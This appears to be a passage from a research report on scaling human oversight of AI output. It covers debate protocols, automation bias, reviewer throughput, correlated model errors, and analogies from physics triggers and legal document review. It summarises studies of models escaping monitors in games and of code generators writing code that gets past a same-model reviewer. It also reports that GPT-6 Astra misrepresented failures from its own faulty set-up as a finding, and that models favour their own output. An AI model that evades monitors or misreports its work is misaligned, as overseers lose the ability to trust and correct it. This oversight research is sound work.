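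The protocol works under two main assumptions. One is that the AI can answer every subquestion that an honest argument raises. The other is that the argument is stable, meaning that if each support has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is modest. An argument that collapses when any one support fails is unstable, and Alice loses with it even if every part is true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol then returns no answer instead of a false one.

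These assumptions are demanding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that pieces of evidence can look independent when many of them come from the same source, which makes an argument less stable than it seems. Wide trees also require a problematic amount of computation. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of supports at each step. For ten supports, that factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to rebuild the example with fewer branches per level. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theory also doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a trial with a small language model in which training didn't find it.

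*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob wins the debate if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her supports at random, with probabilities that depend on how the supports combine. The number of debates he needs grows with ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, compared with qᵈ for reading the whole tree.

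For the tree with ten supports at each of four levels, much depends on how many supports a claim needs. Suppose Alice asserts that all ten are true at every level, and Bob picks among them with equal probability:

| Supports that a claim needs | Minimum false supports if the claim is false | Bob's chance of reaching a false endpoint in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
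| At least eight | 3 | 1 in 123 | 369 |
| At least six | 5 | 1 in 16 | 47 |

If an argument still holds when some of its supports fail, 47 judgements can be nearly as useful as 10,000. But random debates are worse than reading everything when the argument needs every support. Plans are often fragile in this way, since one missed fuel delivery can stop an operation even if everything else goes well.

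Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than ρᵈ if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them, so better debating rules alone won't be enough for fragile arguments.

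### From training to approval

Even perfect versions of these methods would mostly not approve individual outputs. Irving and colleagues write that after training, the model can give its answer without a debate. They expect a model of the judge to decide most debates during training, because human time is expensive.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is that, if training reaches the right equilibrium, the trained model answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε. With ε at 0.1%, up to 50 of 10,000 answers could still be wrong, and the theorem provides no way to identify them. Achieving this error rate in a four-level debate with ρ = 2 requires that each of the two main assumptions fail on no more than about one question in 32,000. The questions must also come from the same distribution as in training. The online summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*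 therefore claims that debate with continued training is sufficient only in low-stakes contexts, where no single mistake is disastrous.

Some researchers want more than a good average. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described the hope that for every answer people rely on, a human has at some point fully understood why it is correct. A company could pursue this by having AIs debate each item before it takes effect. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI defends a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, and another attacks it. Their dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company runs, which a person can look up without reading the code.

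If each debate ended in a one-minute check, the organisation with 10,000 items a day would need 28 reviewers instead of 139. But the number of checks would still rise with the number of items, so growth in volume could soon use up the saving.

To avoid that, the organisation would have to let a model judge most of the debates and test it by having people judge a sample of the same debates. The test is essential because an AI judge may not benefit from debate as a person does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference.

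The other methods could help with approval in more limited ways. Amplification suits a few important items, since a person with a team of AI helpers can examine one plan question by question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the assisted person inspects the model itself as training changes it, so the amount of human work depends on the number of model versions rather than the number of outputs.

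The assistants from recursive reward modelling could shorten each check by summarising the item. The reward model could also score every output and send the lowest-scoring ones to people, but it would be poor at finding faults in the system it had trained. A separate reward model would be safer, because the system has already learned to score well on the original one, and its remaining faults will tend to be ones that the original can't detect.

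An automated reviewer can follow written principles, with people handling the cases where the principles conflict. Weak-to-strong training might produce a reviewer that is better than its human teachers, but when it disagreed with them about an item, they could not easily tell whether it had corrected their mistake or made one of its own.

A few researchers have designed methods for approval from the start. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a protocol with formal guarantees for deployed agents that take many actions in sequence.

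### Quantity, cost and delay

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher and one of the inventors of iterated amplification, argues that oversight is mainly a problem of volume, because people could understand any one of an AI's actions given enough time but don't have time to investigate them all. The purpose of scalable oversight is then to get better judgements from the same amount of human time, or equally good ones from less. People usually argue for scalable oversight by imagining an AI so advanced that no human could understand what it does, but Shlegeris considers that use less central.

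A project therefore has to choose how much reviewer time to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can detect. Some actions may be so subtle that all of the project's reviewer time wouldn't be enough, which makes them impossible to check in practice. Shlegeris finds it implausible that early transformative models, which may not be much smarter than people, would often take dangerous actions of that kind, but very plausible that their actions would be too subtle to check in the few minutes that each one gets.

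In training, the time people spend on each judgement could rise considerably. If large models learn more from each example, developers might do best with far fewer and far more careful labels. A team with 420 hours can spend two and a half minutes on each of 10,000 outputs, or more than four hours on each of 100. Reviewers who approve outputs for use cannot make the same trade, because an unchecked output takes effect however much the model learned from the checked ones.

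Shlegeris also distinguishes between having too few judgements and getting them too late. If 70 reviewers each take four hours over an item, they can finish about 100 items in a six-hour day, but each agent whose action is under review may have to wait at least four hours. Hiring more reviewers would increase the number of finished reviews without making any single review faster, whereas AI assistance can increase the number and also shorten each review.

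His argument is weaker where a reviewer would need a thousand times the budget to notice anything, because nobody will spend a month on a single routine action.

The argument also bears on the statement by Bodkin and colleagues in October 2026 that they knew of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Taken literally, it is wrong. Shlegeris had written about exactly this problem two years earlier, and several papers from 2026 treat human attention as a limited supply:

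- *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety filter that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second gives the reviewer more to oversee but has a worse outcome, because routine alerts use up the attention that the dangerous action needed. These are results from modelling, not from studies of people.
- *READY or Not* (2026) proposes to report how much human oversight an AI agent needs alongside its reliability and operating cost. It traces the idea of supervision as a budgeted resource to the scalable-oversight literature itself.
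- *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the supervision of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, and calls for clear rules on when an agent must stop and ask a person.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Casserini and colleagues for tools that help people review code written by agents. Bodkin and colleagues' own comprehension audits also spread limited human attention over a large volume of work. They calculate that if the responsible staff would fail an audit on a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure.

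They stress the word "human", and debate and amplification do hand much of the work to AI. A narrower version of their claim would also be easier to defend, since most of this literature is theory, models and proposals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is premature to rank the main methods for agents in production, partly because open-ended work often lacks intermediate answers that anyone can check.

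## Experiments on human reviewers, alone and with AI help

Methods that reduce the need for human judgement still depend on people to pick the winner of a debate, check the sample or deal with the items that an automated reviewer refers to them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people check machines, at first mostly in flight simulators, and people do it worse than most approval procedures assume.

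### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and in a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation.

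*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, reports that faulty computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely in a pooled analysis of studies on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. At that rate, a doctor who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 without the faulty advice would misjudge about 25 with it.

Some experiments have found far larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

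| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, and few hospitals would keep using a product with that error rate.

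Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases using either unaltered ChatGPT advice or a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score was about 85% with the unaltered advice and 73% with the altered advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to judge its output.

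In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then asked experts whether they agreed with the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings at least as often when the AI's assessment was wrong (21% of the time) as when it was right (17%).

Some of the evidence for automation bias may reflect careless participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who are paid per small task, so they gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the mammogram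 results, because those readers were radiologists.

Who does the checking also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group had about 61% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and other factors. People's background in AI made no measurable difference. West Point selects its students carefully, though, so military training may not be the cause.

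### Accountability and other remedies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Mosier and colleagues (1996) tested accountability in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* by having students and commercial pilots do simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who said they felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made significantly fewer errors. This may partly be because conscientious people both feel accountable and check more. Putting a reviewer's name on every approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will feel accountable.

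*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, describes flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. A manager who holds reviewers responsible for clearing the queue shouldn't expect the same benefit. In another simulation, crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not fix weak review.

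The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Check the box!* reports that people did better after researchers told them about automation bias and urged them to verify the system. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* says that training about the bias, prompts to verify and exposure to the machine's failures have had little success. The doctors in the ChatGPT experiment had also received training.

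People who consult more references make fewer commission errors on average, but some open information that contradicts the machine and still follow the machine. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right document is therefore weak evidence that the review was meaningful.

Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities, lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the task from scratch, so the machine saves little or no time. An organisation could do this for a sample or for its most dangerous items, but not for 10,000 items a day.

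### Rare errors and hurried reviewers

People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

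If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of errors as the AI improved. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 items a day and improves so that 1% are bad instead of 10%. Reviewers who used to miss 160 of 1,000 bad items would now miss 30 of 100. The number of missed errors would still fall, but only about fivefold for a tenfold improvement in the AI. These miss rates come from visual search, and the effect could be weaker or stronger when people review code or plans. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a similar effect, in which highly accurate automation increases automation bias.

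In a follow-up study in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that the volunteers had become more willing to answer "nothing there", not worse at seeing the targets. Several attempts to change this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert when targets became rare again. An organisation that already plants faulty items to test its reviewers could also use them for this practice, provided it tells the reviewers what they missed.

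A reviewer's beliefs about the error rate can do as much damage as the rate itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) demonstrated this with a language model as the reviewer. When the model was told that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true figure, it looked something up in every review. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs, assuming each escaped error took ten hours to fix. The experiment shows that skipping checks can be a sensible response to bad information, which better statistics could correct, but it doesn't show that people would respond as strongly.

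The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts performed better overall with AI advice, but they abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more damaging.

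Even if time pressure doesn't change how much people trust the machine, hurried review can still be unsafe because they have less time to check. Patent examiners granted more invalid patents when promotions cut the time they were given for each application.

### Does AI help save reviewers' time?

AI can help reviewers by pointing out possible faults or gathering evidence. Most experiments on such help measure accuracy per item, but an organisation with too many items needs to know how much a reviewer achieves in an hour:

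faults found per hour = 60pc / s

Here p is the share of items that are bad, c is the share of bad items the reviewer catches, and s is the number of minutes per item. AI help that raises c can still lower the result if reading its suggestions raises s by more.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of texts. In summaries that people had written with a deliberate flaw, evaluators found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. That is two-thirds more flaws, so evaluators would find more per hour only if using the critiques made each check less than two-thirds longer.

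McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On errors that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. People working with the AI also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the AI did alone. These results concern the quality of critiques and don't show how many code changes a reviewer could get through in a day.

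Experiments on debate have had similar results. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The judges' lack of access to the stories was important. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but had mixed effects on other tasks. That study used no human judges, so it provides no evidence about how much time human reviewers would need.

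*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), an older experiment with human debaters and human judges, came closer to measuring time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultations. If reading time is proportional to length, a judge would reach about two-thirds more correct answers per hour with debate. This leaves out the debaters' time, which matters less when the debaters are machines.

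The newest results are weaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded judges' beliefs before each debate, so that their prior knowledge would not be counted as a benefit of debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect, although the paper says the benefit carried over. An organisation could hardly rely on judges who are wrong 42% of the time to approve dangerous items. However, the paper reports that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, so an organisation might accept confident verdicts and spend more time on the other cases.

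*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker model score a stronger model's answers. This question concerns training labels and does not involve people's time.

### An experiment that measured accuracy and time

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to measure human reviewers both alone and with AI help. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year for default judgments, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Staff lawyers have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases that the court had granted. The files averaged 55 pages, which at four minutes a case left less than five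 seconds a page. In 4% of the cases, a defect should have prevented any judgment, in 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

The researchers built an assistant that uses language models to assess each requirement and shows the user the quotations and tables behind its recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains came on requirements that involve a long search through the file, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

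A reviewer who spends 25.9% less time on each item can check 35% more items in an hour. The organisation with 10,000 items a day would then need 103 reviewers instead of 139. But if its volume grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's capacity to run AI agents, it would need 139 reviewers again in about ten weeks.

Even with the assistant, the court's lawyers would not have enough time for careful review. The law students who prepared the study's correct answers spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case. If the assistant saved the same proportion of their time, they would still need more than ten minutes, but the court's lawyers have only four. Worledge and colleagues call the test conservative because the students in the experiment had more time and resources than court staff do. However, busy lawyers might accept recommendations without opening the citations.

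The form of the help affects how much time it saves. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time on a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *Trusting the Tool* describes research that may explain the difference. The research found that explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can check a highlighted date against the file in seconds, but has to read the original to find out what a summary leaves out.

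This kind of help suits the court's task because the law sets a fixed list of requirements and the evidence is in the file. Reviewers of a military plan or a research proposal often have neither.

### More faults found, more false alarms

An AI reviewer that reports more possible faults finds more real ones, but it also gives people more to read. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code-review model, described the choice as a matter of costs. A comment is worth making if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of checking it and the harm it does if it is wrong. In symbols, with q for the chance that the comment is right, the condition is:

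qB > v + (1 − q)w

B is the harm the fault does if nobody fixes it, v is the effort of checking the comment, and w is the harm a wrong comment does. Suppose checking takes ten minutes and a wrong comment does no further harm. Warnings about faults that would take ten hours to repair are then worthwhile even if only one in 60 is right. If the faults would take 15 minutes to repair, two-thirds of the warnings have to be right.

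Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. Trębacz recalled comments that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed that the model was right. At an hour per check, the warning about the ten-hour fault has to be right at least one time in ten to be worth checking. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain.

According to Trębacz, GPT-5 reports a great many issues when asked for every possible one, and fewer but more reliable ones when asked only for serious bugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exhaustive setting makes 30 comments on a code change, of which eight are right, and the selective setting makes five, of which four are right. Each takes ten minutes to check:

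| Setting | Real faults per change | Checking time per change | Real faults per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 8 | 300 minutes | 1.6 |
| Selective | 4 | 50 minutes | 4.8 |

The exhaustive setting would do better on a test of accuracy per item. But a team with more changes than it can review would find three times as many faults with the selective setting, which is an advantage unless the faults that setting leaves out are the serious ones. The trade-off can change, since Trębacz said that access to the whole code base improved the reviewer and that further training made its comments much more precise than those of the basic GPT-5 model.

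Benchmarks that count only the errors found can mislead because they leave out false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst 30, and all the systems together 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the study does not show how long an editor would need to pick the real errors out of the combined reports.

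False alarms matter most when errors are rare. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of correct outputs. If they performed equally well on 10,000 items, of which 100 were bad, they would catch 44 bad items and object to 990 good ones. Someone would have to investigate all of these objections, and only about one in 24 would be right.

### Models that supervise stronger models

Human time would matter less if people supervised one trusted model, that model supervised a stronger one, and so on up the chain. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

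Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the two players' scores in that game. The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, and one game in 11 when its score is 400 points lower. The researchers then estimated how each score changes with a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on a public leaderboard.

One of the games is a wargame about a fictional company that is close to building an AI as capable as people. Every simulated month, the company's AI and its monitor each send five actions to a narrator, played by the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The narrator combines them into a story and tells each side what it would have seen. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models and found that more capable models were better monitors but hardly better at escaping.

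The estimated success rates are low. For a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and with the best number of steps in the chain, oversight succeeds in 9.4% of wargames, 10.0% of games about hidden flaws in code, and 13.5% of games of Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer. Debate reaches 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. A longer chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and two steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time.

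The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were playing roles, and a model told to act out an escape may behave differently from one that is really trying to escape. The games were also less varied than one would expect from their number. The narrator kept reusing certain ideas, and a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appears in 12% of the transcripts. No person judged any of the games, so the study doesn't measure accuracy per item or per hour of human time.

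The results are more relevant to supervising AI that outperforms its supervisor than to reviewing large volumes of output. A company with more output than people can check can assign its strongest model to review the work, which removes the gap in ability. The review then depends on whether the model can detect its own mistakes.

### Shared blind spots

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. An automated reviewer with that preference would tend to approve the drafts that most need a person's attention.

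In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the set-up.

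Models can also be biased towards their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this self-preference in eight models, which answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Differences in quality, the order of the answers and explicit knowledge of who had written them did not explain the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple measures of self-preference can mistake good judgement for bias, because a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. That objection is weaker here because even models whose answers ranked among the weakest favoured their own. An automated reviewer with this bias would tend to be too lenient towards drafts written by the same model.

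One form of self-preference may be easy to reduce. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own text but correct the same error in someone else's. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested, and inserting a marker that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3%. Giving the draft to the same model in a new conversation, as somebody else's work, should also avoid some of the problem, though the model would still have the same training and so the same gaps in knowledge.

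Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the study covered more than 350 models, and on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

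Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others, so good models that err are likely to choose it. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that harder questions do not explain much of the trend. People are likely to hand more checking to AI as it gets better, so they would rely more on its second opinions while those opinions became less independent.

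*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the three models, this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

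Litvak's results look better, since the systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one alone, possibly because different models may check different parts of a paper, whereas a forecast requires a single answer. But every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *EduPanel*'s human experts also caught only 40% of the errors the AI had missed, compared with 51% of its false positives. People may therefore be poor at catching missing information that the AI overlooks, unless they work from a list of what should be there.

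*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why such a list would also help an AI reviewer. A reviewer that receives only the code can check whether it is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. If the same family of models wrote the code, the reviewer is likely to accept any misunderstanding behind it. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are parts of the same model, and Trębacz acknowledged the risk that the generator will write code that gets past the reviewer by default. Trębacz also said that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe to deploy, which removes the human scepticism that might catch a mistake shared by the generator and reviewer.

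An organisation can look for blind spots that models share even without correct answers to compare with. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. In the paper, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove the blind spot. The test cannot detect a false belief that the models hold consistently, so a clean result does not show that they are independent.

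In *Import AI 459*, Clark describes a proposal from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for work in which AI systems do safety research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a large collection of papers, and another would try to find them with help from AI. If the organisers also recorded the second team's hours with and without AI, they would learn how much the help adds to review capacity.

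## Data analysis that people no longer inspect in full

Particle physicists discard nearly all their data before anyone sees it. Lawyers let software set aside much of the material in a large lawsuit, and Swedish radiologists have tried reading most mammograms once instead of twice. All three groups have measured what they miss, so their experience shows what an organisation needs before it can safely stop inspecting AI output in full.

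### Collisions that nobody sees

The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, makes bunches of protons cross inside its detectors. *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* (Trocino, 2025), a talk about one of the two general-purpose detectors, puts the rate at about 30 million crossings a second. Each crossing produced about 60 collisions in the latest run, whose last proton collisions took place on 16 May 2026 (CERN Courier, *The LHC completes its third run*, 2026).

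Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. At 1.5 megabytes each, saving every event would take 45 terabytes of storage a second. A system called the trigger therefore chooses which events to keep. Toffolin (2026), in *The ATLAS Trigger System*, describes how it works at ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector:

| Stage | Events kept per second | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Custom electronics, using coarse readings from parts of the detector | about 100,000 | under 2.5 microseconds |
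| Software on about 60,000 processor cores, using the full readings | about 3,000 | typically within 300 milliseconds |

ATLAS therefore keeps about one event in 10,000 and permanently discards the rest. Nobody inspects the saved events one by one, because 3,000 a second is nearly 11 million an hour. For some analyses, ATLAS saves only a 4.5-kilobyte summary of each event, which let it record up to 6,000 more events a second in 2022.

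The trigger's efficiency is the share of wanted events that it keeps. To measure it, ATLAS saves some events at random, regardless of what the trigger would have decided, but the interesting events are extremely rare. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) explains that physicists would need billions of random events to get a few thousand that a typical trigger selects. At one random event a second, collecting three billion would take 95 years.

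To get around the shortage, physicists simulate events that contain a known particle, run them through the trigger's selection and count how many pass. The result is only as accurate as the simulation, so they also need to check it against real collisions.

Physicists measure a trigger's efficiency by testing it on events collected by another trigger. A trigger that selects events with muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, can collect events for testing a trigger that selects events with missing energy, because the two rely on different parts of the detector. If the muon trigger saves 1,000 events that the missing-energy trigger should also have selected, and the missing-energy trigger fired for 940 of them, its efficiency is 94%.

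A variant called tag-and-probe uses particles that come in pairs. A Z boson can decay into two tau leptons, one of which turns into an electron or muon while the other turns into a narrow spray of particles. If the electron or muon caused ATLAS to save the event, the spray is in the data whether or not the tau trigger detected it. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026) used this method in *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* and found that the single-tau trigger caught 90–98% of taus well above its energy threshold. The simulated efficiencies needed corrections of no more than about 5%.

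These methods fail if the two triggers tend to miss the same events. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011) lists this correlation as a source of uncertainty and describes using simulation to estimate it. Companies that test one automated reviewer against another would have the same problem. Suppose both reviewers always miss the same 10% of faults, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. The first will catch 80% of the faults that the second finds, so its catch rate will appear to be 80% when it is actually 72%. Given how many errors language models share, the overestimate could be much larger.

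Measuring how well a filter works also uses capacity that could have gone to physics. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) reports that in the previous run about 15% of the software stage's output bandwidth went to support triggers, which measure efficiency, estimate backgrounds and monitor the system. If an organisation with 70 reviewers set aside the same share of their time, it would spend 756 of its 5,040 daily checks on measuring how well its filter works.

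If the software crashes or runs out of time before it reaches a decision, ATLAS saves the event for later recovery. Before physicists install new trigger software, they run it on about a million stored events, chosen to include rare types, and compare the results with a reference.

None of this protects against missing a kind of event that nobody has thought of. Physicists can measure efficiency only for signals that they can simulate or recognise, and randomly selected events would reveal an unforeseen signal only if it were common. In the latest run, better tracking software let ATLAS add triggers for unusual signals such as tracks that vanish partway through the detector, but physicists first had to think of a particle that would leave such a track.

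### Documents that no lawyer reads

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have to search millions of emails to find them. Technology-assisted review lets people read only part of the collection. In the version that Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, it works roughly as follows:

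1. A lawyer gives the software a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document.
2. The software ranks the collection by how likely each document is to be relevant.
3. People read the highest-ranked documents and mark each as relevant or not.
4. The software learns from those decisions and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. People repeat the cycle until they have found substantially all the relevant documents, which they can test by sampling the ones they set aside.

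In another version, people mark a fixed sample and the software then classifies everything else. Lawyers judge both versions by two measures:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

A review that selects everything has perfect recall and terrible precision.

The early evidence came from a public competition in 2009. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared two teams that used such software with the competition's official reviewers, who were law students and professional document reviewers. They estimated that the teams did better than the reviewers would have if they had read the entire collection. One team came from Cormack's own university, and the software is long out of date. But the study undermined the assumption that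 having a person read every document is the most accurate method.

Language models have since removed the need to train the software on examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of the approach, gave GPT-4 the same kind of written instructions that lawyers prepare for human reviewers. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a larger comparison, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A 24-person team using older ranking software spent about 1,123 hours on the review, while a lawyer using a language-model tool spent about 18, according to Keeling's *Results Are In*, published on the website of the tool's vendor, Relativity.

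An expert then read 1,000 documents chosen at random, without seeing either result, and judged 73 of them relevant. The published percentages imply these counts for the sample:

| | Team with ranking software | Language model |
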